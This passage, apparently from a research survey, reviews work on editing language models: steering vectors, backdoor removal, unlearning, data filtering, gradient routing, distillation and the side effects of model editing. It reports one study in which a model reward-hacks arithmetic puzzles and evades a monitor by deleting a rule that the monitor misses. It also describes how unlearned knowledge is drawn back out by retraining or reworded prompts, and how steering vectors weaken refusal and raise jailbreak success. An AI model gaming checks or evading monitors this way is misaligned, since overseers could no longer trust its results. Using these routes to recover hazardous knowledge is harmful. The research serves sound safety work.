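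Hewitt built these vectors by optimisation to show that they could exist, so they don't tell us how often an ordinary difference of averages behaves this way. He rejects the objection that his vectors are unnatural, arguing that averages in thousands of dimensions are odd objects too and that optimised vectors generally steer better. Either way, if Alder tests a steering vector at strength 2, it shouldn't assume that strength 4 will do more of the same. If it wants to combine a vector against flattery with vectors against several security flaws, it has to test the combination.

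### When nobody has examples of the failure

All the successful corrections above began with examples of the failure. A backdoor is harder to correct because the model misbehaves only when it meets a trigger, such as a particular phrase, and the user may not know what the trigger is or that one exists. *Ghost Hunt* (Harabor, Ye and colleagues, November 2026) was motivated by the more than 9,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face whose names indicate that someone has removed their refusals. Most of these models are uploaded by individuals, any of whom could have added a backdoor at the same time.

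The researchers tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models with up to 8 billion weights. They used a direction built from six general questions that Anthropic had published for detecting such models with probes. It worked no better than random directions, so a direction that can reveal a hidden behaviour doesn't necessarily control it. No single steering intervention switched off the backdoor across a whole family of models without breaking the models.

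A direction built from the trigger worked better, but a user who knew the trigger could avoid it. A developer who has found a model's trigger might still want to repair the model, and that is more likely to work. *Backdoor Attribution* (2025) reports that switching off about 3% of attention heads, or about 31 in a model with 1,024, made backdoor attacks succeed over 90% less often. The researchers found those heads by first identifying the backdoor's features in the activations, which is hard for someone who has downloaded an unfamiliar model.

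Harabor and colleagues also found that multiple-choice tests can miss the damage that steering does to written answers. Researchers often use such tests, including MMLU, to argue that a correction has few side effects. A multiple-choice answer may be a single letter, while a written answer can have hundreds of tokens, any of which could be wrong. If steering gave each token an independent 1% chance of a serious error, 99% of one-letter answers would be free of such errors, but only about 5% of 300-token answers would be ($0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$).

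## Does an internal edit remove the cause or only hide it?

Multiple-choice tests can miss knowledge that an edit has left behind, just as they can miss the damage it has done. An edited model that picks the wrong letter may have lost the relevant knowledge, or may still have it but no longer use it. The difference matters little to Alder as long as customers see the right name. It matters much more to a developer that wants to remove a model's knowledge of how to attack computer networks before publishing its weights, because anyone who downloads the weights can study them and train them further. Removing knowledge in this way, called unlearning, is therefore the hardest test of whether an internal edit lasts.

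### What it would take for knowledge to be gone

Suppose a question has four possible answers, and the original model gives the right one 90% of the time. A model that never saw the relevant text would guess, and be right about 25% of the time. After the developer applies an unlearning method, the model says "I don't know" 97% of the time, gives the right answer 2.4% of the time, and gives each of the three wrong answers 0.2% of the time. The method would pass an ordinary test because the model now rarely gives the right answer. But when the model does answer, it is right 80% of the time ($2.4/3.0$), well above the 25% expected from guessing, so the method has suppressed the knowledge without removing it.

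The comparison with a model that never saw the text is the standard that Yoon and colleagues want to reserve the word "unlearning" for. Because exact equality is rarely achievable in large models, Yoon and colleagues also give a relaxed version:

$$\text{Dist}\big(P(\Theta'),\, P(\Theta_R)\big) \le \tau$$

Here $\Theta'$ is the model after unlearning, $\Theta_R$ is the model retrained without the data, and $\tau$ is the largest acceptable difference. $P$ is a distribution of models, since training involves chance. Researchers have to choose how to measure the distance, and they often compare the models' answers to a set of prompts. Two models can match on those prompts and still differ on others, or respond differently to more training.

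By this standard, a lower score isn't always better. The retrained model might guess some answers or get them partly right, in which case a model that scores zero by refusing every question on the subject is further from the target. Training can leave behind skills as well as facts. Yoon and colleagues imagine a model trained without permission on worked maths solutions. If it can no longer reproduce them but still solves hard problems of the same kinds, the data may still be influencing it, unless the retrained model can solve those problems too.

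According to *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026), researchers usually test whether the model can still reproduce the material, whether someone could detect that the material was in the training data, and whether the model's general ability has survived. To find out whether the knowledge is absent or merely unexpressed, they can also compare the probabilities of the possible answers (as in the example above), use prompts designed to draw out the answer, retrain the model and see what returns, or examine its activations. If the knowledge comes back, it was there all along, but failing to recover it doesn't prove that it is gone, because a different test might still find it.

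### Facts that came back together

If researchers retrain an unlearned model on the facts it was supposed to forget and it then repeats them, it may simply have learned them again. To avoid this problem, Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, split the facts into two parts that nobody could infer from each other, then retrained the model on one part and tested it on the other. Accuracy on the second part returned to 88% of its level before unlearning, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news report on this and later work.

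To see why this is strong evidence, suppose Alder has made its model forget the names of 100 of Birch's customers, and somebody then retrains it on 50 of them. Those 50 names contain no information about the other 50, so a model that had really lost the others should give few or none of them. If the original model knew them all, a return to 88% means that the retrained model gives 44 of the other 50. The information must have been in the weights throughout, and the retraining only restored access to it. Something similar may explain why a few safety examples quickly restore refusal in a fine-tuned model.

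Only someone who can train the model and already has some of the facts can apply this kind of pressure. A company that serves its model only through its own website can prevent outsiders from training it, so the result is most worrying for published weights and for services that let customers fine-tune. Some edits also hold up better than others. After the lookup edits in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, only about 20% came back.

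### Two hundred authors who don't exist

Most people who question a model can't retrain it, so it also matters whether prompts alone can bring back unlearned facts. In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft compared six unlearning methods on TOFU, a benchmark with 20 questions about each of 200 invented authors. Because the authors are invented, a model can't have learned about them elsewhere. The researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on all 4,000 questions and answers, then tried to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors.

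Two of the methods, SPUL and ICUL, leave the weights alone and change what goes into the prompt. The other four train the model further. An older approach, gradient ascent, runs ordinary training in reverse and keeps making the correct answers less likely, which can badly damage the model. NPO is gentler. If $\rho$ is the correct answer's probability divided by the probability that the original model gave it, NPO minimises

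$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{2}{\beta}\log\big(1 + \rho^{\beta}\big)$$

and the strength of its push against the answer is proportional to

$$\frac{2\rho^{\beta}}{1 + \rho^{\beta}}$$

At the start, $\rho = 1$ and the strength is 1. With $\beta = 1$, the strength falls to about 0.02 when the answer is a hundredth as likely as it was at the start. Training therefore weakens once the answer is improbable, whether or not the model still has the information behind it. SimNPO is a simplified version, and AltPO also rewards plausible alternative answers. RMU instead redirects the activations produced by the material to be forgotten, much as circuit breakers do for harmful text.

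TOFU's main score, Forget Quality, uses a model that never saw the forgotten authors as its reference. For each question $q$ it takes the ratio

$$R = \frac{\text{average probability of the wrong answers to } q}{\text{probability of a reworded right answer to } q}$$

and compares the unlearned model's ratios with the reference model's. The score is the p-value of a statistical test for a difference between them, so a score near 1 means that the test found no sign of one. With two authors to forget there are only 40 questions, and a modest difference could easily go undetected.

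Gupta and colleagues then had another model rewrite the questions in eight styles designed to get around the unlearning, trying again when an attempt failed. They did this only for the four methods that train the model, and only with two forgotten authors. The last column shows how often the answers revealed the forgotten information.

| Method | Forget Quality, 2 authors | Forget Quality, 20 authors | Leaked under pressure, 2 authors |
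|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.919 | 0.942 | 72.8% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 0.984 | 74.7% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 0.994 | 75.3% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 0.581 | 84.3% |
| SPUL | 0.266 | 0.001 | not tested |
| ICUL | 0.405 | 0.006 | not tested |
| No unlearning | | | 87.5% |

SimNPO's forgetting score is almost perfect, but the model it produced leaked only about 13 percentage points less than a model that had forgotten nothing. When there were more authors to forget, the prompt-based methods failed even without pressure.

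The leak rates are probably too high, though. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how much it revealed, and anything above 0.2 counted as a leak. When one of the researchers checked ten answers by hand, without seeing the scores, three of the judge's decisions were wrong. In two of those, the model had invented its answer. For example, one author's parents were a florist and a game developer, but the model said they were an architect and a journalist, and the judge scored that answer 0.739. Repeated attempts also give the judge more chances to make such a mistake.

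Some of the answers are also easy to guess. The paper's leading example of a leak is that an author surnamed Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City. Gupta and colleagues compared the leak rates with those of the model before unlearning, but a model that had never read about these authors would be a more useful comparison, because it would show how often this kind of judge reports a leak when there is nothing to reveal. There is some evidence that guessing doesn't explain all the leaks. If it did, the same questions should leak from every model, but the leakage scores of different methods were only weakly correlated (at most 0.29). The experiment also used only one small model and two authors, so the gap between 73% and 84% is weak evidence of a real difference.

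Without pressure, the models seemed to leak much less. The researchers translated the 40 questions into seven languages, and only 33 of 1,116 answers, or about 3%, met their threshold for a leak. But that threshold was based on how many words an answer shared with the reference answer. If the reference was in English, an Arabic answer would almost never meet it, whatever it revealed. The rates were 10% for German, 5% for Spanish and zero for Arabic, Hindi and Japanese, roughly what one would expect from such a flaw.

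### Where the answer gets blocked

If the knowledge is still there, something in the model must be keeping it out of the answer. In their November 2026 study of neurons, Shone and Dunlap looked for that mechanism in public models that others had already put through unlearning. The models were supposed to have lost the knowledge tested by WMDP-cyber, the 1,987 multiple-choice questions on cybersecurity in a benchmark on hazardous knowledge.

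On the usual version of the test, where the model picks a letter, some of these models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing. Shone and Dunlap then removed the letters and compared the probabilities each model gave to the text of the four answers. In 14 of the 23 models, 凤凰网 reports, the right answer still ranked first on most of the questions the model had answered correctly before unlearning.

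Some right answers may rank first because they sound more sensible than the alternatives, so not every such case proves that the model remembers the material. But the right answer ranked first most of the time, and guessing would put it there only about a quarter of the time. The result also doesn't show that the other nine models have lost the material, because there are two ways to hide an answer and this test detects one better than the other.

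In the first pattern, text about a particular subject, such as cybersecurity, disturbs the model's activations, and the rest of the computation goes wrong. Shone and Dunlap compare this to a backdoor, with the topic as the trigger. According to 凤凰网, the methods that looked most successful on the usual test follow this pattern. In models made with two of them, the right answer ranked first on only 32% to 47% of the questions, but on 72% to 84% when the researchers counteracted the disturbance. A model can therefore still have most of the knowledge even when a comparison of the answers' probabilities suggests that it is gone.

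Gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO and a method called TAR all produced the second pattern, which appears near the output. The model seems to work out the right answer about halfway through its layers, and then, shortly before the end, a group of neurons that respond to every kind of text become much more active and suppress it. In some of the models, this suppression depended on a few dozen of roughly 460,000 neurons. The suppression works much like an output filter and has a similar weakness, since the answer exists in full just before it is blocked. Unlike a filter, though, the block is in the weights, so everyone who downloads the model gets it too.

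Shone and Dunlap conclude that most of the methods they tested "appear to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it". Hiding the knowledge still adds some protection when a company keeps the model behind its own interface, where users can't inspect the block, but it adds much less when the model file is published.

The study of individual facts in the companion post suggests what more thorough removal involves. According to 凤凰网, it took changing between 44 and 273 neurons for 15 of the 18 facts that Shone and Dunlap tested. When they intervened on the neurons that helped the model recall that Gabriel García Márquez wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, it named Jorge Luis Borges, another Latin American author. A model that had never learned the fact would make roughly the same kind of plausible guess from the remaining clues, so this looks more like removal than a refusal does. But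 it took up to 273 neurons to do this for one fact, and a field such as cybersecurity contains a great many.

### Leaving the knowledge out of the training data

Unlearning trains a finished model to change its outputs or activations, and training can often do this most easily by blocking the unwanted knowledge instead of removing it. Developers can avoid this problem by filtering the material out of the data before training. If the filter catches everything, the resulting model is the reference that Yoon and colleagues want unlearned models to match.

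*Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested filtering knowledge relevant to weapons of mass destruction out of a model's training data. Rathi and Radford (2026) report in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that the researchers filtered the data partly with a list of blocked terms, and that the resulting model, which had 6.9 billion weights, withstood deliberate retraining ten times as well as models with the best safeguards that developers can add after training.

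That work removed whole documents. Rathi and Radford removed individual tokens, because a model can learn from a few words in an otherwise harmless document. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model trained on English documents, picked up some French from phrases quoted in them. To keep Alder's next model from learning the Birch association, a document filter would have to discard a whole cooking article because one sentence mentions Birch's chatbot, while a token filter would drop only that sentence.

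The researchers used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge because the models they could train, which had 61 million to 1.8 billion weights, are too weak to reveal much about real hazards. They wanted the models to be bad at medicine but still good at biology. A classifier labelled each token as medical or not. In one method, training ignored the medical tokens when computing updates. In the other, it also replaced them with a placeholder.

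They measured the effect as a slowdown in training. If $L_{\text{filtered}}(C)$ is a filtered model's error on medical text after training with an amount of computation $C$, they looked for the smaller amount $C'$ at which an ordinary model does equally badly:

$$L_{\text{ordinary}}(C') = L_{\text{filtered}}(C), \qquad \text{slowdown} = \frac{C}{C'}$$

For the largest model, document filtering slowed learning by a factor of about 30, and token filtering by a factor of more than 7,000. An ordinary model would learn as much medicine in one hour of training as the token-filtered model learned in 7,000. The exact figure is uncertain because it seems to depend on extending the trend for ordinary models well below the smallest one Rathi and Radford trained, and their models span only about a factor of 100 in computation. But the gap between 30 and thousands is large enough to remain even if the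 estimate is well off. Both kinds of filtering became more effective as the models grew.

Other tests gave similar results. The filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss on biology, other sciences or the humanities. The token-filtered model answered common health questions correctly about a tenth as often as an ordinary model. The pattern was similar when Rathi and Radford scored the exam questions by the probability of each answer's text, the kind of test that exposed 14 of the 23 unlearned models. Token filtering was also ten times as robust to deliberate retraining as a leading unlearning method.

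Rathi and Radford found that token-filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than the ordinary model did. Refusing evidently requires a model to recognise the subject, which is much easier than knowing it. In earlier studies of toxic language, by contrast, models that saw less of it in training were harder to teach to respond properly to it.

The classifier takes a small fraction of the computation needed for training, but filtering has to happen before training, so it can't repair an existing model. Mistakes in labelling are also hard to correct. If the developer sets the threshold low to catch nearly everything, the model loses some knowledge of biology along with the medical knowledge being filtered out. If the developer later decides that the filter was too broad, it has to train the model again. By contrast, Anthropic corrected its overly broad biology classifier within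 weeks.

Filtering the training data also limits what the model knows for every user. Anthropic can give vetted specialists the model behind Claude Fable 5 with some of its safeguards lifted, but a company that had filtered the data would need to train a second model for them. Users can also supply documents about a subject that was filtered out, so filtering protects best against people who don't already have the right documents.

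### Confining a capability to weights that can come out

Gradient routing offers a way to decide later. The developer reserves some weights for the unwanted capability, and steers what the model learns from the labelled examples into them. Let $M = 1$ for an example that a classifier has flagged and 0 for any other. With a step size $\eta$, the kept weights $\theta_K$ and the removable weights $\theta_R$ change by

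$$\Delta\theta_K = -\eta\,(1 - M)\,\nabla_{\theta_K} L, \qquad \Delta\theta_R = -\eta\,\nabla_{\theta_R} L$$

so flagged examples change only the removable weights. After training, the developer deletes those weights.

The attraction over filtering is that the classifier can miss some examples. A one-number model like the one for preventative steering explains why. Let $k$ be the amount of unwanted knowledge in the kept weights and $r$ the amount in the removable ones, and suppose that training pushes $k + r$ from 0 towards 5. If the classifier flags 80% of the relevant examples, $r$ learns from all of them and $k$ from only a fifth, so $k$ grows a fifth as fast. Training stops when the two add up to 5, with

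$$r \approx 4.17, \qquad k \approx 0.83$$

Deleting $r$ removes 83% of the knowledge. If a data filter missed the same 20% of examples, only $k$ could absorb them, and with enough training $k$ would reach 5.

Real models may do better than this. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), which introduced a successor called SGTM, measured how strongly each example changes the two sets of weights when nothing is labelled. Examples of the unwanted material mostly changed the removable weights. Once the labelled examples have established where the knowledge is stored, the unlabelled ones tend to add to it in the same place.

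*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the same idea can remove habits, in this case reward hacking, where a model earns its reward by a trick instead of doing the task. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on arithmetic puzzles where it had to return a solution and the code that checks it. The model could cheat by replacing the check with one that always passes, or by deleting the rule that each number may be used only once. A monitor detected every case of the first trick and none of the second.

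With no intervention, the model learned to replace the check most of the time. When the researchers penalised whatever the monitor caught, the model stopped replacing the check entirely but deleted the rule in about 26% of its attempts. A developer who trusted the monitor would have thought the problem was solved. The researchers' method, GRAFT, adds two sets of new neurons to every MLP and lets flagged attempts change only one of them, which can later be removed. The monitor doesn't affect the reward, so the model gains nothing by evading it. With both sets in place, the model still cheated in up to 38% of attempts, but it hardly cheated after the researchers deleted the removable set. On a version of the puzzles that made cheating impossible, it then solved about 16 percentage points more than it had before this training.

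Deleting neurons doesn't explain the result by itself. When both sets of neurons learned from all the data and the researchers then deleted one set, the model cheated in about 22% of attempts. Preventative steering reduced the cheating but didn't eliminate it, and the model solved fewer puzzles than with GRAFT. In a separate experiment, Qwen3-32B learned from recordings of coding agents, some of which had cheated. The GRAFT version never cheated, even when prompts encouraged it to, and solved as many tasks as a model trained on perfectly filtered recordings.

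GRAFT has drawbacks too. For the puzzles, the researchers also had to train the model with the removable neurons switched off, on coding problems where cheating was impossible, because otherwise nothing would have trained the version they meant to release. An undetected trick also may not always end up in the removable weights with the detected ones. It did here, where both tricks involved tampering with the same piece of code, and in several toy tasks, but the tricks that a monitor misses in practice may have less in common with the ones it catches.

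With a single training run, a company could store hazardous knowledge in removable weights, then run the complete model for specialists it has vetted and a version without those weights for everyone else. If it published only the reduced version, that file would contain no hazardous knowledge for anyone to unlock, except whatever had leaked into the remaining weights. Like filtering the training data, this has to be planned before the model learns the material.

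### Training a new model on the unlearned one

A developer that already has a model could copy its behaviour into a new one. In distillation, a student model learns to match a teacher's predictions at every token:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_t D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot \mid x_{<t}) \,\big\|\, \pi_{\text{student}}(\cdot \mid x_{<t})\big)$$

A student model distilled from an unlearned model is trained only on that model's outputs. If the unlearned model still works out a dangerous answer in its middle layers and blocks it before the final layer, nothing in the training pushes the student to develop the same hidden computation.

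*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) tested this by making models unlearn Korean in one set of experiments and multiplication and division in another. With three standard unlearning methods, the models quickly relearned the missing ability when trained further. Student models trained from random weights to imitate these models showed the same unlearning but took substantially longer to relearn. Rathi and Radford say such students can match a model trained only on harmless data.

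Distilling a model after unlearning is one of the few ways to turn suppression into something close to removal once the original model has been trained. But it means training a new model from scratch, which is a lot of work for one correction. A company that already planned to distil its large model into a smaller one could unlearn first and get the benefit with little extra work.

Distillation can also make a weaker safeguard more durable. *DUET* (2026) started with a model prompted not to answer questions about Harry Potter, and trained another to behave the same way without the prompt. When users didn't try to cancel the instruction, the prompted model scored 4.5 on the forbidden questions and the trained one 6.0, compared with 40.0 for a model with no restriction. When a user tried to cancel it, the prompted model's score rose to 37.6, but the trained model's rose only to 7.3. However,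 DUET distils a refusal, which further training can erode, and this test used only one kind of prompt.

How much of the knowledge a student inherits depends on how completely the teacher's outputs hide it. In the example with four answers, a student that exactly matched the unlearned model would also be right in 80% of the cases where it answered. By that reasoning, the 14 models that still ranked the right answer first on most questions would make poor teachers, and a developer should compare the probabilities a model assigns to the answers before distilling it.

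## What new failures do internal edits cause?

An internal edit can leave the old knowledge in place, and it can also change behaviour the developer didn't mean to change. These side effects can appear in any answer, including answers unrelated to the original failure. A filter's side effects are mostly false positives, so its developer knows what to count.

### How a small change spreads

Some damage comes from shared components, such as the neuron that adds "John" to answers about both a Gospel and a password cracker. Other damage comes from directions that overlap without being the same. If Alder steers its model with a vector $v$ at strength $\alpha$, any component that reads the activations along a direction $w$ receives an extra

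$$\alpha\, w^\top v$$

Suppose steering along $v$ makes answers shorter, and $w$ is the direction the model uses to refuse. Both vectors have length 1, and their cosine is $-0.2$. Steering along $v$ at strength 10 also moves every activation 2 units away from refusal. The model will still refuse a request that was 5 units past the refusal threshold, but it will answer one that was only 1 unit past.

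Weight edits spread in a similar way, because each edit also partly changes the output for every key that overlaps with the edited key. One such change may be too small to notice, but over many edits it matters whether the changes cancel. If 1,000 edits each disturb an unrelated fact by an amount $\varepsilon$ in random directions, the total is about $\sqrt{1000}\,\varepsilon \approx 32\varepsilon$. If they all disturb it in the same direction, the total is $1000\varepsilon$. Keys are far from random. Park and colleagues found that a part common to thousands of subjects accounted for most of AlphaEdit's effect on neighbouring subjects, so nearly every edit probably disturbs the same facts. How far those changes cancel depends on how much the new answers have in common.

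*Knowledge in Superposition* (2024) argues mathematically that, in general, the more that facts overlap in storage, the more each edit interferes with original knowledge and with earlier edits. The paper reports such overlap in language models generally and suggests that larger models with sparser designs might be easier to edit.

### What the early editors did to models

At first, researchers mostly edited one fact at a time and checked little besides that fact and closely related ones. In *Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models*, Gu, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested whether edited models could still do other tasks, using four editing methods, three models and eight skills, including dialogue, summarising and school maths. Scores tended to fall as edits accumulated. One method looks for neurons linked to a fact and changes their output weights. A single edit with this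 method cut the scores of the 7-billion-weight version of the first Llama model to nearly zero on every task, even though it changed less than 1% of the weights.

Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, tracked the damage as they made one edit after another. In GPT-J, ROME's edits nearly always worked at first, but the model's recall of neighbouring facts and earlier edits slowly got worse, as did its scores on four language tasks. Then, abruptly, new edits began to fail, and the model lost most of the earlier ones and could no longer do the language tasks. This happened after 100 to 1,000 edits, depending on which facts were edited. With MEMIT, mass forgetting began after about 1,400 edits, and GPT-J largely kept its other skills.

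Gupta and colleagues attribute the damage to drift in the edited layer. The other layers were trained to use its original output, and eventually that output changes too much for them to use. But the edits that wrecked the ROME models did the same damage when each was the first edit to an untouched model, so they didn't depend on accumulated drift. These edits moved the layer's weights about 400 times as far as normal ones, so an editor could catch them by rejecting any edit that moves the weights too far. The gradual damage is harder to prevent because no single edit stands out.

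Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, also found single edits that ruined a model. When they collected the hard cases and made them in sequence, nearly every method they examined broke the model within a few edits. They proposed a cheap alarm called perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text $x_1, \dots, x_T$:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})\Big)$$

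A sharp rise after an edit strongly predicted poor results on other tasks, and computing it takes far less work than running those tasks.

Most of these experiments used small, older models. *Should We Really Edit Language Models?* (2024) found that editing harmed smaller models more and that models trained to follow instructions declined more slowly. The early results may therefore exaggerate the damage to a large modern chat model.

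### A feedback loop in the edited weights

The abrupt breakdown has a fairly simple explanation, which Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last*, derive from the editing formula. If $C$ in ROME's formula is the identity matrix, edit number $n$ changes the sum of the squared weights in the edited matrix by

$$\lVert W_n \rVert^2 - \lVert W_{n-1} \rVert^2 = \frac{\lVert v_{\text{new}} \rVert^2 - \lVert v_{\text{old}} \rVert^2}{\lVert k \rVert^2}$$

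where $k$ is the key, $v_{\text{old}}$ is the matrix's current output for it, and $v_{\text{new}}$ is the output that the edit installs. The matrix therefore grows whenever the new value is longer than the one it replaces, and in the researchers' measurements it usually was. The editor finds the new value by starting from the current output and adding to it. A larger matrix gives larger outputs, so later edits install still longer values, which enlarge the matrix further.

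The matrix grows roughly exponentially with the number of edits. If each edit enlarged it by 0.1% (a made-up figure), it would be 2.7 times its original size after 1,000 edits and about 148 times after 5,000. A developer who tested the model after 500 edits would see little wrong.

Limiting the size of each update doesn't stop the loop, because the values can keep growing through many modest updates. In 2024 Gu and colleagues proposed RECT, a remedy of roughly this type that keeps only the largest relative changes in each update. It preserved over 94% of editing performance in their tests, but when Liu and colleagues used it for 19,086 successive edits to Llama 3, the model got none of the edited facts right.

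Their own remedy takes one line of code. Before each edit, it rescales the new value to a fixed length $\tau$, the typical length of a new value in the unedited model:

$$v_{\text{new}} \leftarrow \frac{\tau}{\lVert v_{\text{new}} \rVert}\, v_{\text{new}}$$

After 20,877 rescaled edits from CounterFact, made one at a time, Llama 3 preferred the new answer to the old one for 98.0% of the edited facts, compared with 51.0% under plain MEMIT. A model producing noise would pass this lenient test half the time, so MEMIT's edits had in effect been lost. The rescaled edits still damaged neighbouring facts. Llama 3 ranked the right answer first for 89.8% of them before editing but only 60.4% afterwards, not far above guessing.

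### How far KLOD reduces the damage

Jeong, Kim and Kang (2026), in *KLOD*, looked to the training objective for the cause of the damage. Ordinary fine-tuning rewards a model for making the new answer more likely, which the model can do either by raising that answer's score or by lowering the scores of all other words. Lowering the other scores scrambles those words' ranking. The reward also never stops, so training keeps strengthening an answer that is already likely enough.

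KLOD fine-tunes a single MLP matrix with an objective that addresses both problems. For one token of the new answer, it minimises

$$\max\Big(0,\ \log\tfrac{\alpha}{1-\alpha} - \log\tfrac{p}{1-p}\Big) + \lambda_1 D_{\text{KL}}(q_0 \,\|\, q) + \lambda_2 D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi)$$

The first term pushes the token's probability $p$ up to a threshold $\alpha$, normally 85%, and then switches off. In the second term, $q$ is the model's distribution over all the other tokens, rescaled to add up to 1, and $q_0$ is that distribution before the edit. The third term keeps the model's predictions $\pi$ within the question close to the original predictions $\pi_0$.

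Suppose Alder's model gives "Birch" 80%, a third company 15% and "Alder" 5%. After a perfect KLOD edit, "Alder" has 85%, and the other two split the remaining 15% in their old proportions, with 12.6% for "Birch" and 2.4% for the third company. The old answer remains the most likely alternative by design. This helps limit side effects, but may also make it easier for other text in the prompt to bring "Birch" back.

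The table gives results for Llama 3 after 3,000 CounterFact edits. LocFT-BF is ordinary fine-tuning confined to the same matrix, and UltraEdit is a method designed for long runs of edits. The third column is the share of predictions on unrelated prompts that did not change, and the last is an average over five tests, including maths, general knowledge and translation.

| Method | Edited facts | Reworded questions | Unrelated prompts unchanged | General ability |
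|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 0.9% | 1.2% | 100% | 62.1% |
| ROME | 15.4% | 3.7% | 1.0% | 17.5% |
| AlphaEdit | 80.3% | 59.4% | 15.8% | 25.5% |
| UltraEdit | 35.9% | 18.8% | 6.4% | 60.8% |
| LocFT-BF | 99.8% | 55.8% | 1.9% | 41.9% |
| KLOD | 99.7% | 47.4% | 44.8% | 60.8% |

KLOD is much better than its rivals at leaving other answers unchanged, mostly because of its second term. Without that term, only 9.2% of the unrelated predictions stayed the same. Even with the full method, more than half of them changed, although general ability fell by only 1.3 points. A company that checked only general ability would have thought the edits nearly harmless.

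Raising the threshold $\alpha$ to almost 100% increased success on reworded questions to 62.4% but cut the share of unchanged predictions to 19.5%. This trade-off varies between models. In Qwen2.5-7B, KLOD did better on reworded questions (68.1%) but worse on unrelated ones (29.5%).

On the easier zsRE questions, Llama 3 kept 86.5% of its unrelated predictions after 3,000 edits. Jeong and colleagues went up to 150,000 edits on this dataset, after which the model kept about 60% of those predictions and about 90% of the edits still worked. Those are large numbers for a method that changes one matrix, but KLOD trains repeatedly on the whole set of edits together. A company that corrects a few facts each week doesn't have next year's corrections in advance, so it would have to test whether the results hold when edits arrive separately.

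Another way to limit the damage is to put the edits somewhere the rest of the model relies on less. *EngramEdit* (2026) works on models with a lookup memory indexed by short sequences of words, and changes only selected entries in that memory. It also penalises large changes to entries the model uses often. After 5,000 successive edits, the model kept over 96% of its average score on six general tasks, although it lost noticeably more on paraphrase detection. Most current models don't have such a memory, so the method can't be used on them.

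How many edits a method can handle also depends on which facts are edited. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) studies edits to several facts about the same subject, where the keys are nearly identical. On Llama-3.1-8B, its method's overall score fell from 67.3% after 20 consecutive edits to 59.2% after 40. Alder's corrections to its own model's name, maker and release date would be edits of this kind. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026), which proposes a rival method, still argued in September that existing editors either achieve little more than memorisation or fail to prevent damage as edits accumulate.

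### Harmless steering that weakens refusal

A developer may not see adding a steering vector to make a model more helpful as a safety decision. Xiong, He and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Externalities*, built two such vectors entirely from harmless examples and added them to Llama-2-7B-Chat, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B-it. One vector made the models less inclined to refuse ordinary requests, and the other made them answer in JSON, a format that programs can read.

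As intended, the helpfulness vector cut Gemma's refusals of harmless requests from 18% to 1%, and the JSON vector raised its share of valid JSON from 69% to 81%. The researchers then gave the steered models the 400 harmful requests in HarmBench, a standard safety benchmark. With the helpfulness vector, Llama 3 complied with 38.5% of them, up from 2%. With the JSON vector, Llama 2 complied with 11.5%, up from 0%. Steering also made models more vulnerable to automated attacks that keep rewording a request. Against Llama 2, the strongest attack's success rate rose from 77% to 95% with the helpfulness vector and to about 89% with the JSON vector. The two weaker attacks also succeeded more often, though the researchers tested them on only 50 requests.

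A vector against refusing harmless requests also reduces refusals of harmful ones, which is not very surprising. The JSON result is stranger, and Xiong and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that steering changes the model's predictions most over the first few tokens, where refusal training also has most of its effect. An answer in JSON normally opens with a bracket, not with "I cannot". The other is that steering makes harmful requests look harmless inside the model. On a two-dimensional map of the activations, about 60% of the harmful requests moved to the harmless side. Such maps distort distances, so this is weaker evidence than the change in the first tokens. In a preliminary test, including harmful prompts among the examples used to build the vector reduced the problem and kept most of the benefit.

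In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) tested vectors for a range of character traits on six models with 3 to 32 billion weights. On plain harmful requests, steering usually changed the success rate by less than 15 percentage points. When the requests used simple jailbreak templates, steering raised the rate by as much as 57 points or lowered it by as much as 50, depending on the trait. Vectors for flattery and openness to new experience generally made the models easier to attack. A vector for hostility to LGBTQ rights made them harder to attack, so a better safety score doesn't necessarily mean a better model. That vector also sharply increased refusals of harmless requests.

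The researchers traced these effects to overlap with the refusal direction $\hat r$, which is the average activation on harmful requests minus the average on harmless ones. In five of the six models, a vector's cosine similarity with $\hat r$ accounted for at least 85% of the variation in how the vector affected attack success. The smallest model showed no relationship between the two.

The overlap with the refusal direction accounts for only part of the change in attack success. When Li and colleagues projected that direction out of each steering vector, the change shrank by only about 15% to 25% in the five larger models. They suggest that refusal involves more than one direction, or that later layers rebuild the part they removed. Either explanation would fit the evidence that models can produce the same behaviour in several ways. A developer therefore can't make a steering vector safe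 just by subtracting its overlap with one refusal direction.

### What it costs to strengthen refusal

Steering can also make a model refuse more, but this causes problems elsewhere. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) found a feature in Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, that became active when the model refused. They held it at a high value in every conversation. The table shows the results at two strengths and the effect of a written instruction to consider safety.

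| Condition | Refuses unsafe requests | Refuses safe requests | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 58.3% | 6.0% | 68.8% | 82.5% |
| Written instruction | 69.5% | 18.1% | 68.0% | 83.5% |
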